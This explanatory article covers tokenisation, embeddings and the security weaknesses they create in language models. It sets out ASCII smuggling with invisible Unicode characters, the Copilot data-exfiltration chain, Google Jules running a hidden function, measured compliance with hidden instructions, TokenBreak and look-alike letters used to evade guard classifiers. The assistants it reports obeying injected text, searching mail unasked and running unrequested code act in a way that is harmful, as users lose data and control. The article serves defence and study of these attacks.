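# How tokenisation and embeddings create security weaknesses in large language models

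## How text becomes tokens and vectors

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Neural networks operate on numbers, so a separate program, the tokeniser, first splits the text into pieces called tokens. Each token comes from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and the tokeniser replaces it with its number on that list. Inside the model, each token number selects a vector, a learned row of numbers called an embedding.

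This translation matters for security because people and other programs handle the same text in different forms. A moderator reads letters on a screen, a keyword filter compares characters, and a second model that screens for abuse may split the text into quite different pieces. An attacker can look for text whose apparent meaning differs between these forms. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers mostly inherit their tokenisers with little scrutiny, and that adversarial testing should cover the tokeniser as well as the model.

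### One sentence from characters to tokens

OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) demonstrates the company's tokeniser on the sentence "tiktoken is great!", which has 18 characters, counting the spaces. Software identifies each character by its code point, the number the Unicode standard assigns it. By convention, code points are written as "U+" followed by the number in base 16, so the letter t is U+0074 and the exclamation mark is U+0021.

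Code points then become bytes, units with 256 possible values. The usual encoding is UTF-8, an internet standard specified in *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003). Unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation take one byte each, with the same value as the code point, so the example sentence is 18 bytes long. Other characters take more bytes. *Neural Machine Translation without Embeddings* (2020) gives two for an Arabic character, three for a Chinese character and four for an emoji.

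The Greek capital alpha, U+0391, is an example of a character that takes two bytes in UTF-8. Its number in binary is 01110010001. These eleven digits fill the places marked x, in order, in the two-byte template 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx, which gives 11001110 10010001, or CE 91 in base 16. On most screens this letter looks exactly like the Latin A, U+0041, but the Latin letter is stored as the single byte 41, so a program that compares bytes treats them as different characters.

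In UTF-8, each character has only one valid byte sequence, but careless decoders accept others. Yergeau's example is the invalid pair C0 80, which a naive decoder turns into U+0000. A security check that searched the raw bytes for 00 would miss it. Attacks that pass a check in one form and reach the reader in another therefore existed well before language models.

The last step before the model is the cut into tokens. OpenAI's o200k_base vocabulary produces six:

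| Token | Code points | Bytes (base 16) | Token number |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | U+0074 | 74 | 83 |
| ikt | U+0069 U+006B U+0074 | 69 6B 74 | 8251 |
| oken | U+006F U+006B U+0065 U+006E | 6F 6B 65 6E | 2488 |
| (space)is | U+0020 U+0069 U+0073 | 20 69 73 | 382 |
| (space)great | U+0020 U+0067 U+0072 U+0065 U+0061 U+0074 | 20 67 72 65 61 74 | 2212 |
| ! | U+0021 | 21 | 0 |

The splits do not depend on meaning. Here, the ordinary English word "token" in "tiktoken" is split between two pieces, with "t" at the end of one and "oken" in the next. An older OpenAI vocabulary, cl100k_base, splits the same name into "t", "ik" and "token".

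### Where the cuts come from

Most current models split text into tokens using byte-pair encoding (BPE), originally a data-compression method. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it for translation systems, which at the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and handled other words poorly. Training starts from single characters plus an end-of-word marker, shown here as a dot (·). The program counts all neighbouring pairs in a sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again.

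Their sample code contains a corpus of four words: low (five occurrences), lower (two), newest (six) and widest (three). The initial vocabulary has 11 symbols, made up of ten letters and the end marker (·). The pairs e+s, s+t and t+· tie as the most frequent, with nine occurrences each, all in newest and widest. The code breaks the tie by selecting the pair it counted first.

1. It joins e and s into es.
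2. It joins es and t into est, again with a count of nine.
3. It joins est and the end marker into est·, which brings the vocabulary to 14 symbols.

The word "lowest" does not appear in the corpus. The tokeniser splits it into single characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them, which yields four tokens, l / o / w / est·. Two more rounds of training would add "lo" and then "low", reducing "lowest" to low / est·. The method can therefore handle words that are missing from the corpus, as long as their letters appear in it. This toy version could not handle "lowly", because the corpus contains no y.

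Byte-level BPE avoids unknown symbols by starting from bytes. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues point out that a base vocabulary covering every Unicode symbol would need more than 130,000 entries before the first merge, at a time when whole BPE vocabularies held 32,000 to 64,000. A base vocabulary of bytes needs only 256. Since every string consists of bytes, the tokeniser can encode any string, including one with characters that a screen does not display.

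GPT-2's developers also noticed that plain BPE wasted vocabulary entries on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they stopped it from merging different categories of character, except for spaces. The example sentence shows the same pattern, with "great" including its leading space and the exclamation mark as a separate token.

A byte-level token can be smaller than a character. In *Neural Machine Translation with Byte-Level Subwords*, Wang, Cho and Gu (2019) found that 46% of the tokens in their 2,000-entry vocabulary for Japanese and English contained fragments of characters, compared with 4.3% for English and German. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a nine-character Japanese birthday greeting, which the o200k_base vocabulary splits into eight tokens. The second character, 誕, has two of its bytes in one token and the third in the next. Neither token is readable text by itself,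 so a filter that inspected tokens one at a time would miss the character.

WordPiece, the method used in Google's BERT model, splits text differently. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier step that normalises the text (rewrites equivalent or similar characters in one standard form) and separates the words. WordPiece then takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of a word, removes it, and repeats on the remainder. Pieces from inside a word carry the prefix ##, so "johanson" may become johan and ##son. The method works from left to right, never revises an earlier choice, and can fail partway through a word. In the paper's example, the vocabulary is a, abcdx, ##b, ##c, ##cdy and ##dz. The string abcdz becomes a, ##b, ##c and ##dz. The shorter string abcd fails because nothing matches the final d, so the tokeniser replaces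 the entire word, including the three letters that did match, with one "unknown" token.

*Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) introduced a third method, Unigram, which gives every vocabulary entry a probability. It scores each possible split of a word by multiplying the probabilities of the pieces, then chooses the split with the highest score. Suppose "low" has probability 0.02, "est" 0.01, "lo" 0.01 and "west" 0.005. For the word "lowest", "low / est" scores 0.0002 and "lo / west" scores 0.00005, so Unigram chooses the first split. Whereas BPE adds pieces during training, Unigram starts with a large set of candidates and repeatedly removes those whose removal least reduces the probability of the training text, always keeping the single characters.

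Kudo's paper also shows that a vocabulary usually allows many splits of one string. It lists five for "Hello World", including Hell / o / world with the numbers 13586, 137, 255 and H / ello / world with 320, 7363, 255. All five spell the same thing, but a translation model treats them as completely different inputs. This causes no trouble in normal use, because the tokeniser produces only one sequence per string, called the canonical tokenisation. The other splits are still valid lists of numbers.

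### A vocabulary fixed before the model

Developers build the tokeniser before they train the model. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, point out that the tokeniser is typically built with a separate algorithm and a smaller dataset, which ideally resembles the model's training data. The two datasets often differ because teams reuse tokenisers across projects. For example, GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 are independent models, but both use GPT-2's tokeniser. One result of this mismatch is the glitch token, a vocabulary entry that appeared rarely or never in the model's training data and that the model therefore handles wrongly.

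Once training starts, the vocabulary is effectively fixed. Everything the model learns about "oken" is attached to the number 2488, so renumbering the tokens would match that information to the wrong text. Developers can still add tokens later. One team extended the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 from 32,000 to 61,000 tokens for Arabic. Each new token needs a vector, and Alqahtani and colleagues describe several ways to choose its starting values, such as using random numbers or averaging the vectors of the tokens the word was previously split into. They find little comparative evidence on which works best.

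### From numbers to vectors

The model first looks up each token's vector in the input embedding matrix, a table with one row of d learned numbers for each of the V vocabulary entries. A token gets the same row wherever it appears in the text. Context affects its vector only afterwards, as the model's layers mix information between positions.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open models whose tokeniser extends the o200k vocabulary to 201,088 tokens. Each token is represented by a vector of 2,880 numbers, so the six tokens of "tiktoken is great!" would enter such a model as six vectors, or 17,280 numbers.

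At the other end of the network stands the output embedding matrix, which also holds one vector per token. The model multiplies its final internal vector with each of these, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. A small example with two dimensions:

- The model's final vector is (1, 2).
- The output vector for " great" is (2, 1), which scores 1×2 + 2×1 = 4.
- The output vector for " fine" is (1, 1), which scores 3.
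- The output vector for "!" is (−1, 0), which scores −1.

A standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, here about 73%, 27% and 0.5%.

Some models use the same table for input and output, which is called tying the embeddings. The smallest version of GPT-2 does this. It has 50,257 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers, so the shared table holds about 38.6 million values. That is 31% of the 124,439,808 parameters that *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) counts in its reproduction of the model. A second table would have added another 38.6 million. The gpt-oss models have untied embeddings. Each table holds 201,088 × 2,880 values, or about 579 million, and the model card lists 1.16 billion for input and output together.

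Model size largely predicts whether the input and output embedding tables are tied (shared) or separate. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied. Within the Qwen3 family, models with up to 4 billion parameters have tied tables, and those with 8 billion or more have separate ones. In small models, tying saves parameters and seems to reduce performance little or not at all. In *on'ona* (2026), a model of 142 million parameters performed slightly worse at the end of training when its tables were separate.

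A shared table is a compromise, though, and it favours the output side. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared two training runs of the open model OLMo-1B, one tied and one untied. After a linear alignment, the tied table had an average similarity of 0.719 to the untied output table but only 0.525 to the untied input table. The paper attributes this to early training, when corrections from the output side are much stronger. The two runs used different versions of the training data, but a comparison of GPT-Neo with Pythia pointed the same way, and strengthening the input side's corrections reduced the bias. Tying matters for security because one bad row in a shared table affects both how the model reads a token and how readily it produces it, whereas in an untied model either can go wrong alone.

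A text embedding, unlike a token embedding, is one vector for a whole passage. A separate embedding model usually produces it. That model also has a tokeniser; OpenAI's text-embedding-3 models, for example, use cl100k_base. Companies store millions of these vectors so they can search text by meaning. In a common arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation, software turns a user's question into a vector, finds the stored passages with the nearest vectors, and adds their text to the language model's input.

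"Nearest" usually refers to cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products, position by position, and |a| is the length of a. If the question's vector is (3, 4) and a document's is (4, 3), both have length 5 and the sum of products is 12 + 12 = 24, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A document at (4, −3) scores 0, because the sum is 12 − 12 = 0. A document at (6, 8) scores 1, the maximum, because it points in the same direction as the question, and its being twice as long makes no difference. Real text embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the formula is the same. It measures how close the vectors are and has no term for whether a document is true or who wrote it.

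### Chat markers, guard models and hostile text

A language model receives a whole chat as one long token sequence. Special tokens, which are reserved for marking structure, show where each message begins and ends. A fixed pattern called the chat template combines them with role names. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to resolve conflicts between instructions by role, ranked from highest to lowest as system, developer, user, assistant, tool. An instruction from the application's developer therefore outranks one in a web page that a tool has fetched. Like other tokens, the markers take up space in the sequence. For GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, OpenAI's guide to counting tokens adds three tokens for every message and three more to open the reply.

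Many services put a guard model before or after the main model. The guard is a separate, usually smaller classifier that labels text as acceptable or not. It has its own tokeniser, which may differ from the main model's. *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs* (Yeung, 2026), a post for the security company HiddenLayer, illustrates this mismatch with a classifier that uses WordPiece, while the large models that such guards protect mostly use BPE.

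Guard models screen for two main kinds of hostile text, prompt injections and jailbreaks. A prompt injection hides an instruction in material that a language model should treat as data. For instance, a restaurant's web page might include a line telling any AI assistant to recommend that restaurant over all others. The victim is generally the user, who in this case would get an advertisement instead of the summary they asked for. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to ignore its safety rules. Writers do not always distinguish between the two terms, and the same token trick can be used for both.

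### What an attacker may control

Attacks on this machinery differ in where the attacker gets in. There are five positions to keep apart.

| The attacker controls or holds | Who is in that position | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The text only | Anyone with a chat box, or anyone whose web page, e-mail or file a model will read | Any characters, but the tokeniser makes the cuts |
| The token numbers | Anyone who runs an open model, or uses a service that accepts numbers directly | Sequences that the tokeniser would never produce |
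| The vectors | Someone whose code runs between the lookup and the model's first layer | Inputs that correspond to no token at all |
| The model files | Someone who can alter the weights, the tokeniser or the chat template | A lasting change in every copy made from those files |
| A stolen database of text embeddings | Someone who has copied a search index | Attempts to recover the original texts |

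The first position is by far the most common, but there are some tokens an attacker in it cannot produce. Land and Bartolo test for these by converting a token number to text and tokenising that text again. If a different number comes back, they class the token as unreachable, meaning that no typed text will ever produce it. Llama 2 and Mistral have many unreachable tokens, such as byte tokens for characters that already have their own tokens. An attacker who can submit token numbers directly can still use unreachable tokens.

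An attacker who controls the vectors directly has even more freedom. A gpt-oss embedding table holds 201,088 vectors of 2,880 dimensions each, and nearly all the points between them match no token. If an attacker uses one of those points as input, a defender cannot convert it exactly back into text for inspection.

Access to the model files creates two different risks. The first is that anyone can download an open model and change their own copy. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the gpt-oss models to bypass refusals, and that it could not then revoke access. The second is that people may download a copy that somebody else has altered. HiddenLayer's researchers have described how an attacker can do this by tampering with the tokeniser alone, without changing the weights.

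An attacker who steals a vector database wants to recover the private text behind the vectors, which might be customers' emails or medical notes. The attacker can do this offline, where the owner cannot see it, and without influencing anything that a model reads or writes.

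## Invisible characters: from hidden instructions in Copilot to the 2026 phishing campaign

An attacker who controls only the text can include characters that do not appear on screen. Unicode has several kinds, each with an ordinary typographical purpose. Most software copies and stores them with the surrounding text, so a model can receive a passage that its user has never seen.

### What the characters are for

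Tag characters occupy the range U+E0000 to U+E007F. They duplicate the printable characters of ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation, at a fixed offset, so the letter A is U+0041 and its tag is U+E0041. Unicode originally meant them as invisible labels for the language of a passage. It has since abandoned that use, but some flag emoji still rely on them. Most national flag emoji consist of two special letters, such as U and S for the United States. England, Scotland and Wales have no two-letter country codes, so their flags use tag characters instead. The AWS post *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* gives the sequence for England as a black flag (U+1F3F4), tags for the letters "gbeng", and a closing tag (U+E007F). Software that recognises the sequence draws the flag of England in place of the black one.

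Zero-width characters take up no room on the line but affect how neighbouring text is displayed. The zero-width space (U+200B) permits a line break without showing a space, which helps in languages such as Thai that do not put spaces between words. The zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) keeps two letters from connecting, and Persian spelling depends on it. The zero-width joiner (U+200D) signals that characters should take a connected form. Several Indic scripts need it for certain letter combinations, and it also combines emoji, so a man, a woman and a girl with joiners between them appear as one family.

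Variation selectors specify which form of the preceding character to draw. The red emoji heart and the plain black heart share a code point, and the selector after it determines which one appears. Other selectors choose between variant shapes of a Chinese character, which can matter in personal names. There are 256 selectors, one for each byte value, so a string of them can encode any data. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* shows that two invisible characters are enough, if one stands for 0 and the other for 1. This method needs eight invisible characters for each English letter, but it works for any text.

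### Why a model can read them

The linguist Mark Liberman gave a harmless demonstration in Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*. Liberman posted a file that displays as a pair of square brackets with nothing inside. Between the brackets are twelve tag characters that spell "Language Log". One reader listed the file's bytes, and there are 51 of them: 48 for the tags, two for the brackets and one for the line ending. The first few letters look like this in UTF-8:

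| Letter | Ordinary byte (base 16) | Bytes of its tag (base 16) |
|---|---|---|
| L | 4C | F3 A0 81 8C |
| a | 61 | F3 A0 81 A1 |
| n | 6E | F3 A0 81 AE |
| g | 67 | F3 A0 81 A7 |

The first three bytes are the same for every letter, and the last is the letter's ordinary byte plus 64. A byte-level tokeniser accepts any string, so it passes the hidden words to the model as a longer but regular sequence, in effect a simple substitution cipher.

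Whether a model can decode text written in tag characters depends on its training. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* suggests that these characters appeared in the training data, which is plausible but unconfirmed. The *Ascii Smuggling* documentation for garak, an open-source scanner for weaknesses in language models, warns that some models decode such text readily and others do not.

Software normally doesn't display stray tag characters. Liberman thought browsers would be safer if they showed gibberish instead. Several readers did see gibberish because their browsers guessed the wrong encoding for the file, which accidentally exposed the hidden text.

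### The Copilot case

According to Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection*, the researcher Riley Goodside first showed on 11 January 2024 that tag characters could carry a prompt injection. Goodside pasted harmless-looking text into ChatGPT, and the invisible part made it generate an image. Within days Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind the blog Embrace The Red, built a tool for writing and revealing invisible text. The technique is now called ASCII smuggling, after the tool.

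Rehberger also found that the characters could carry data out. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's e-mail and documents:

1. The attacker sends an e-mail, or shares a document, containing instructions for Copilot.
2. The user asks Copilot about it. Copilot follows the instructions and searches for other messages, without asking for approval.
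3. Copilot rewrites what it found in tag characters and attaches them to a web link. The user sees a short, ordinary link.
4. If the user clicks, the browser sends the full address, including the hidden part, to the attacker's server.

Rehberger's demonstrations for Microsoft leaked sales data and the one-time codes that protect Slack accounts. The post mentions no real victims. The instructions in the demonstration e-mail were visible, although an attacker could have hidden those as well. At the end of the chain, the tags kept the user from noticing what the link contained.

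Rehberger reported the hidden characters to Microsoft on 17 January 2024, and the company closed the report the next day as low severity. Rehberger replied that the rating would be too low if the flaw formed part of a longer attack, and submitted one on 10 February. Microsoft opened a case three days later. By July the exploit no longer worked, and Copilot had apparently stopped displaying links of this kind. Rehberger asked what the fix was so that other companies could copy it, but got no answer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks*, the write-up appeared on 26 August.

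### Which companies fixed it

The other vendors disagreed about who should fix this. In August 2025, Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* named only OpenAI as having dealt with tag characters in the model or its API. Anthropic, as far as Rehberger knew, did not intend to. That left the problem to every company that built a product on Anthropic's Claude models, including Amazon, which used them in its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. Rehberger showed that invisible text in a file could steer the assistant and, combined with another flaw, run commands on the user's computer. Amazon fixed the assistant within about five weeks of his report but did not publish an advisory.

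In Google's Gemini models, a tolerable weakness became more serious over time. Rehberger told Google in February 2024 that the models responded to hidden tags, and Google accepted the report as a valid bug. The models were not very good at following such instructions then, but Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, followed them frequently. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* describes the consequence for Jules, Google's coding agent. Rehberger wrote a task that contained a visible request for one comment in a program and an invisible request for an additional function. Jules wrote the function and ran it. Anyone who expanded the plan Jules drew up beforehand could see the extra steps, but the system approved the plan automatically.

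In autumn 2025 Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail reported the issue in Gemini again. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that Google declined to act because it considered this social engineering (deceiving a person) rather than a security flaw. That description fits an e-mail summary that repeats a scammer's message, but it fits Jules poorly, because there the hidden text led directly to running code without anyone having to be deceived.

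BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that FireTail also found Grok and DeepSeek vulnerable, but not ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude. The result for Claude seems to contradict Rehberger's. This may be because FireTail tested finished chatbots, whose makers can filter text before it reaches the model, whereas Rehberger tested other companies' products built on the same models. A related trick hides the instruction behind a single emoji, so someone reading the logs would see only the emoji. FireTail's *Peek a Boo Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) reports that this trick worked on Gemini and, at the second attempt, on Grok, but failed on the other four chatbots.

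### How often models obey

Demonstrations of this sort establish that hidden instructions can work, but not how often. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, measured that with 30 trivia questions. Each had a correct visible answer, and invisible text told the model to reply with a different word. Graves encoded the hidden text either in tags or in zero-width characters, with U+200B for 0 and U+200C for 1. "Reply VIOLET", for instance, takes 12 tags or 96 zero-width characters. The system prompt, the application's own instructions to the model, offered one of four levels of help:

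- no hint
- a note that certain code points were present and encoded an instruction
- complete decoding rules
- complete decoding rules, with the hidden text reworded as an order to ignore all previous instructions

Two encodings at four levels, plus a control with no hidden text, gave nine versions of each question, or 270 cases. Graves ran every case at least three times on each of five models, both with and without a tool for running Python code. That comes to 8,100 outputs, and extra repetitions from the pilot phase brought the total to 8,308. The measure was compliance, the share of outputs that gave only the hidden answer:

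| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool makes such a difference because the model can decode the tags with a line of code that subtracts a fixed number from each code point, instead of having to recognise letters in an unfamiliar sequence of tokens.

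These averages cover all four levels of help, however, and the hints mattered as much as the tool. With neither, no model's compliance exceeded 1.1%. With the tool but no hint, compliance ranged from 0 to 11%. The high figures come from tests with both, in which Claude Opus 4 obeyed every benign instruction written in tags and GPT-5.2 obeyed about 70% of those written in zero-width characters.

Graves therefore reads the hinted results as a measure of what models can do, and the unhinted ones as a measure of what an ordinary attacker would achieve. As Graves points out, someone who only writes a web page cannot insert a hint into the system prompt, but a hint may also work elsewhere. In the Amazon Q demonstration, Rehberger put a short visible request to decode just before the hidden text, in the same file, and found that it made the attack more reliable. A realistic attack on these models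 would probably succeed at a rate between those of the two conditions, but *Reverse CAPTCHA* did not test that case.

Some of the paper's summary figures also need care. It ranks the models "with tools on" at 47.4% for Sonnet, 30.1% for Opus, 25.0% for Haiku, 10.3% for GPT-5.2 and 0.9% for GPT-4o-mini. These figures do not match the right-hand column above but are close to the average of the two columns, so the ranking almost certainly combines the runs with and without the tool. The comparison of polite and aggressive wording has a different flaw. Sonnet's compliance rose from 43.7% to 59.6% when the hidden text included an order to ignore previous instructions, but only the lower figure includes the runs without any hint. Opus and GPT-5.2 complied less with the aggressive wording, even though leaving out those runs should have raised their figures, which is better evidence that they had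 been trained to resist it.

GPT-5.2 almost never followed instructions written in tag characters, even when given full decoding rules and a tool, yet it often followed those in zero-width characters. Graves suspects that tokenisers explain this difference between providers. It is at least as likely that OpenAI removes tag characters before the text reaches the model, as Rehberger's account of its fix suggests, which would leave GPT-5.2 with nothing to decode. The claim that Anthropic's models follow instructions in tags more often holds for Opus and Sonnet but not for Haiku, which complied slightly more often with zero-width text (27.5% against 22.5%).

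Newer models have replaced all five, so the percentages reveal little about current systems. The newer models are not necessarily safer, given what happened with Gemini between 2024 and 2025.

### The same characters in spam

The largest known use of tag characters was not an attempt to instruct a model. Microsoft (2026) found it while looking for prompt injections in e-mail. Its researchers had written a rule to detect tag characters, but at first it kept matching harmless messages that contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales. After they excluded those flags, nearly all the remaining matches came from security products and researchers testing the technique. The rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day.

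The messages offered business loans and credit lines and contained no hidden instructions. The senders had put a single invisible tag, the one that corresponds to a space, inside words such as "funding". Recipients read the word normally, but a filter that searches for the seven letters in a row does not find them.

Microsoft thinks the more valuable target was the machine-learning classifiers that now detect much of the spam. Such a classifier may have a token for "funding" that it has learned to associate with loan spam, but a tag character inserted in the word could split it into "fun", some rarely seen byte tokens and "ding". The trick fails if the system removes the tag character before tokenising the text. Spammers have long used zero-width spaces, soft hyphens and look-alike letters in the same way. Tag characters were a new choice, which Microsoft attributes to the attention AI security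 researchers had given them.

Weekday volume ranged from 1 to 2.37 million messages in the first phase and fell to almost nothing at weekends. It had dropped by about 80% by late March and was very low after 15 May. TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* points out that Microsoft gives two dates for the peak, 11 and 26 February. The earlier date comes from a chart that covers only the week before and the week after the campaign started, so it is the peak of that fortnight. The peak of the whole campaign was 26 February, with 2.37 million messages.

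TNW concludes that the evasion failed, and for Microsoft's own customers that seems right. More than 99% of the messages triggered some layer of Microsoft's filtering that did not depend on detecting the tags. Sender reputation was one of these layers. The campaign used about 150 sender domains on its first day, and the twenty busiest had names assembled from 28 words, such as "capital", "boost" and "funding". Roughly 92% of the volume came from a single block of network addresses. Microsoft's system can also convert a message to an image and read the text from that, where the invisible character does not appear.

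The 99% is a company's figure for its own product, and other mail systems may have done worse. The remaining 1% would be nearly 24,000 messages on the peak day. Some may have been delivered, although the tag rule may have caught many of them. The senders relayed their mail through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service whose good reputation makes spam harder to block by origin. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that invisible characters don't change its moderation system's verdict on a message.

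### Removing the characters, and what that breaks

Microsoft recommends deleting or normalising invisible characters before any filter examines a message, and again before an AI assistant reads it. This is easy to justify for tag characters, because deleting them would restore the word "funding", remove any instruction written in tags, and do little harm to legitimate text. AWS notes that the flags of England, Scotland and Wales turn into plain black flags, but a more careful filter can avoid this by keeping those three exact sequences and deleting every other tag.

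Programs have to delete the tags explicitly. Programmers often use NFKC, a standard form of Unicode normalisation, to tidy up unusual characters, but trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* warns that NFKC leaves tags unchanged. AWS found a subtler error in Java programs. Java stores each tag as two halves, and deleting a complete tag can bring together leftover halves on either side to form a new one. AWS solves this by also discarding unpaired halves and repeating the cleaning until the text stops changing.

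Zero-width characters are much harder to filter, because real writing needs them. In the Persian verb *mikhāham* ("I want"), a non-joiner separates the prefix *mi-* from the rest. If a filter deletes it, the two parts connect, which is usually still readable but isn't standard spelling. In Sinhala, the usual spelling of "Sri" in "Sri Lanka" contains a joiner, and without it the combined letter breaks into two with a visible mark between them. Without its joiners, a three-person family emoji becomes three separate people. Deleting variation selectors can turn a red heart black, or replace the correct character in someone's name with a more common variant.

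Graves therefore advises against stripping all zero-width characters and suggests that filters look for the patterns that encodings produce. This is feasible for hidden messages, since Persian uses non-joiners one at a time between letters and no language needs 96 zero-width characters in a row. It is less effective against the spammers' method, which needs only one character per word. Checking the surrounding script helps with that method, because a non-joiner has a function between two Persian letters but none inside the English word "funding". A mail filter, unlike an AI assistant, can also strip all zero-width characters from a temporary copy, check that copy, and deliver the original message intact.

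A filter on incoming text would not have stopped the Copilot demonstration, because the instructions were visible and Copilot itself produced the invisible tags. Stopping it would have required a second filter on the model's output, before the application turned any of it into a link. A system that deletes invisible characters without recording them also destroys the evidence of an attack. trackr.live recommends counting these characters in the raw request before deleting them, because an application's own logs often contain only the cleaned version.

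## TokenBreak and look-alike letters: when a filter and a model read the same text differently

The loan spammers Microsoft tracked in 2026 broke up words like "funding" with an invisible character. Visible changes, such as an extra letter or a letter from another alphabet, can have the same effect. Such a change works against a guard model only if it alters the guard's tokens enough that the guard no longer detects the signal it learned to flag, and the person or model behind the guard can still understand the text.

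The second condition limits how far an attacker can go. Most popular chatbots can recognise many look-alike characters, though not all, according to *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026). Heavy misspelling is harder for them. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025), the open model Qwen3-30B, with its reasoning mode off, solved 94.1% of school maths problems in the original spelling, 48.2% with typos at level 30 on a scale that ran to 100, and 1.1% at level 100. A short instruction probably stays understandable with more typos than a maths problem does, because almost every word in a maths problem matters. Even so, garbled text is less of a threat when a guard protects a weak model than when the same guard protects a strong one, because the weak model may not be able to read it either.

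### TokenBreak

*The TokenBreak Attack* (Evans, Schulz and Yeung, 2025) describes a method that adds letters to chosen words so that a classifier's tokeniser splits them differently while the intended reader still understands them. The three researchers, who work for HiddenLayer, published the method in June 2025 and tested it on nine classifiers, with 1,000 samples each. The classifiers covered three tasks (detecting prompt injections, toxic language and spam) and three tokenising methods.

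For prompt injection, the method overturned 2.09% of the BPE classifier's detections, 11.90% of the WordPiece classifier's and none of the Unigram classifier's. For spam, it overturned 78.93% of the WordPiece classifier's detections, more than six times the share for prompt injection with the same kind of tokeniser, so the result also depends heavily on the task or the individual model. One likely reason is that a spam classifier relies on a few telltale words, so disguising one or two of them is enough, whereas the signs of an injection are usually spread over a whole sentence.

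The tokeniser matters because an extra letter affects each method differently. WordPiece never revises a cut, so an extra letter can shift every later cut. In BPE, it can trigger a different merge early on. Unigram compares whole splits, so if the original word has a high probability, the best split often keeps it intact and leaves the extra letter as a separate piece.

HiddenLayer therefore advises customers to select models with Unigram tokenisers, which they can usually recognise by the model family. This advice is weaker than the zero suggests, because the Unigram injection detector caught only 35.6% of the samples before anyone altered them and so had few detections to lose. A hypothetical WordPiece detector that caught 90% and then lost 11.90% of those would still catch 79%. Chester (2025), in *Tokenization Confusion*, also found that altered text could mislead Llama Prompt Guard 2,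 Meta's injection detector, which has a Unigram tokeniser and normalises its input first. Unigram resists the changes that TokenBreak makes, but a buyer should compare detection rates before tokenisers.

The researchers also propose a defence for classifiers already in use. A Unigram tokeniser first splits the incoming text, and the system then maps the pieces to tokens in the classifier's own vocabulary. If Unigram has separated the added letter from the word, the classifier receives the word's usual token. The classifier's vocabulary and weights stay the same, so it doesn't need retraining. But harmless text may now reach the classifier in splits that were rare in its training data, so an operator would need to check for false alarms too.

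### One letter, two alphabets

Replacing letters with look-alikes leaves the spelling unchanged to the eye. Like the Greek and Latin capital A, the Latin a (U+0061) and the Cyrillic а (U+0430) are identical in most fonts. *Data interference* (2025), a paper on errors in text collections, uses the standard term for such pairs, homoglyphs. In UTF-8 the Latin letter is the single byte 61 and the Cyrillic letter is the two bytes D0 B0. The word "banana" normally takes six bytes:

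62 61 6E 61 6E 61

With a Cyrillic letter in place of the first a, it takes seven:

62 D0 B0 6E 61 6E 61

A keyword filter misses an altered version of "banana", and a tokeniser with a single token for the original word splits the altered one into smaller, rarer pieces.

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured the effect on a detector of AI-written text, which is a classifier like a guard model but has a different task. The detector, based on RoBERTa, flagged every sample in its original spelling. When the researchers swapped 5% of the characters, or about 15 per text, 13% of the samples escaped detection. With 20% of the characters swapped, 41% escaped, and swapping 30% did not raise that figure. According to the paper, the swaps turn common tokens into rare or unknown ones. For RoBERTa, the tokens would be rare rather than unknown, because its byte-level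 BPE can encode any character.

### What Unicode normalisation changes

The standard forms of Unicode normalisation do not cover look-alike letters, even though normalisation is the obvious remedy. They rely on two kinds of equivalence between characters. Canonical equivalence links different encodings of the same character. For example, é can be one code point (U+00E9) or a plain e followed by a combining accent (U+0065 U+0301). Compatibility equivalence links a character to variants that differ in form, such as the wide Latin letters that East Asian fonts provide to match the width of Chinese characters.

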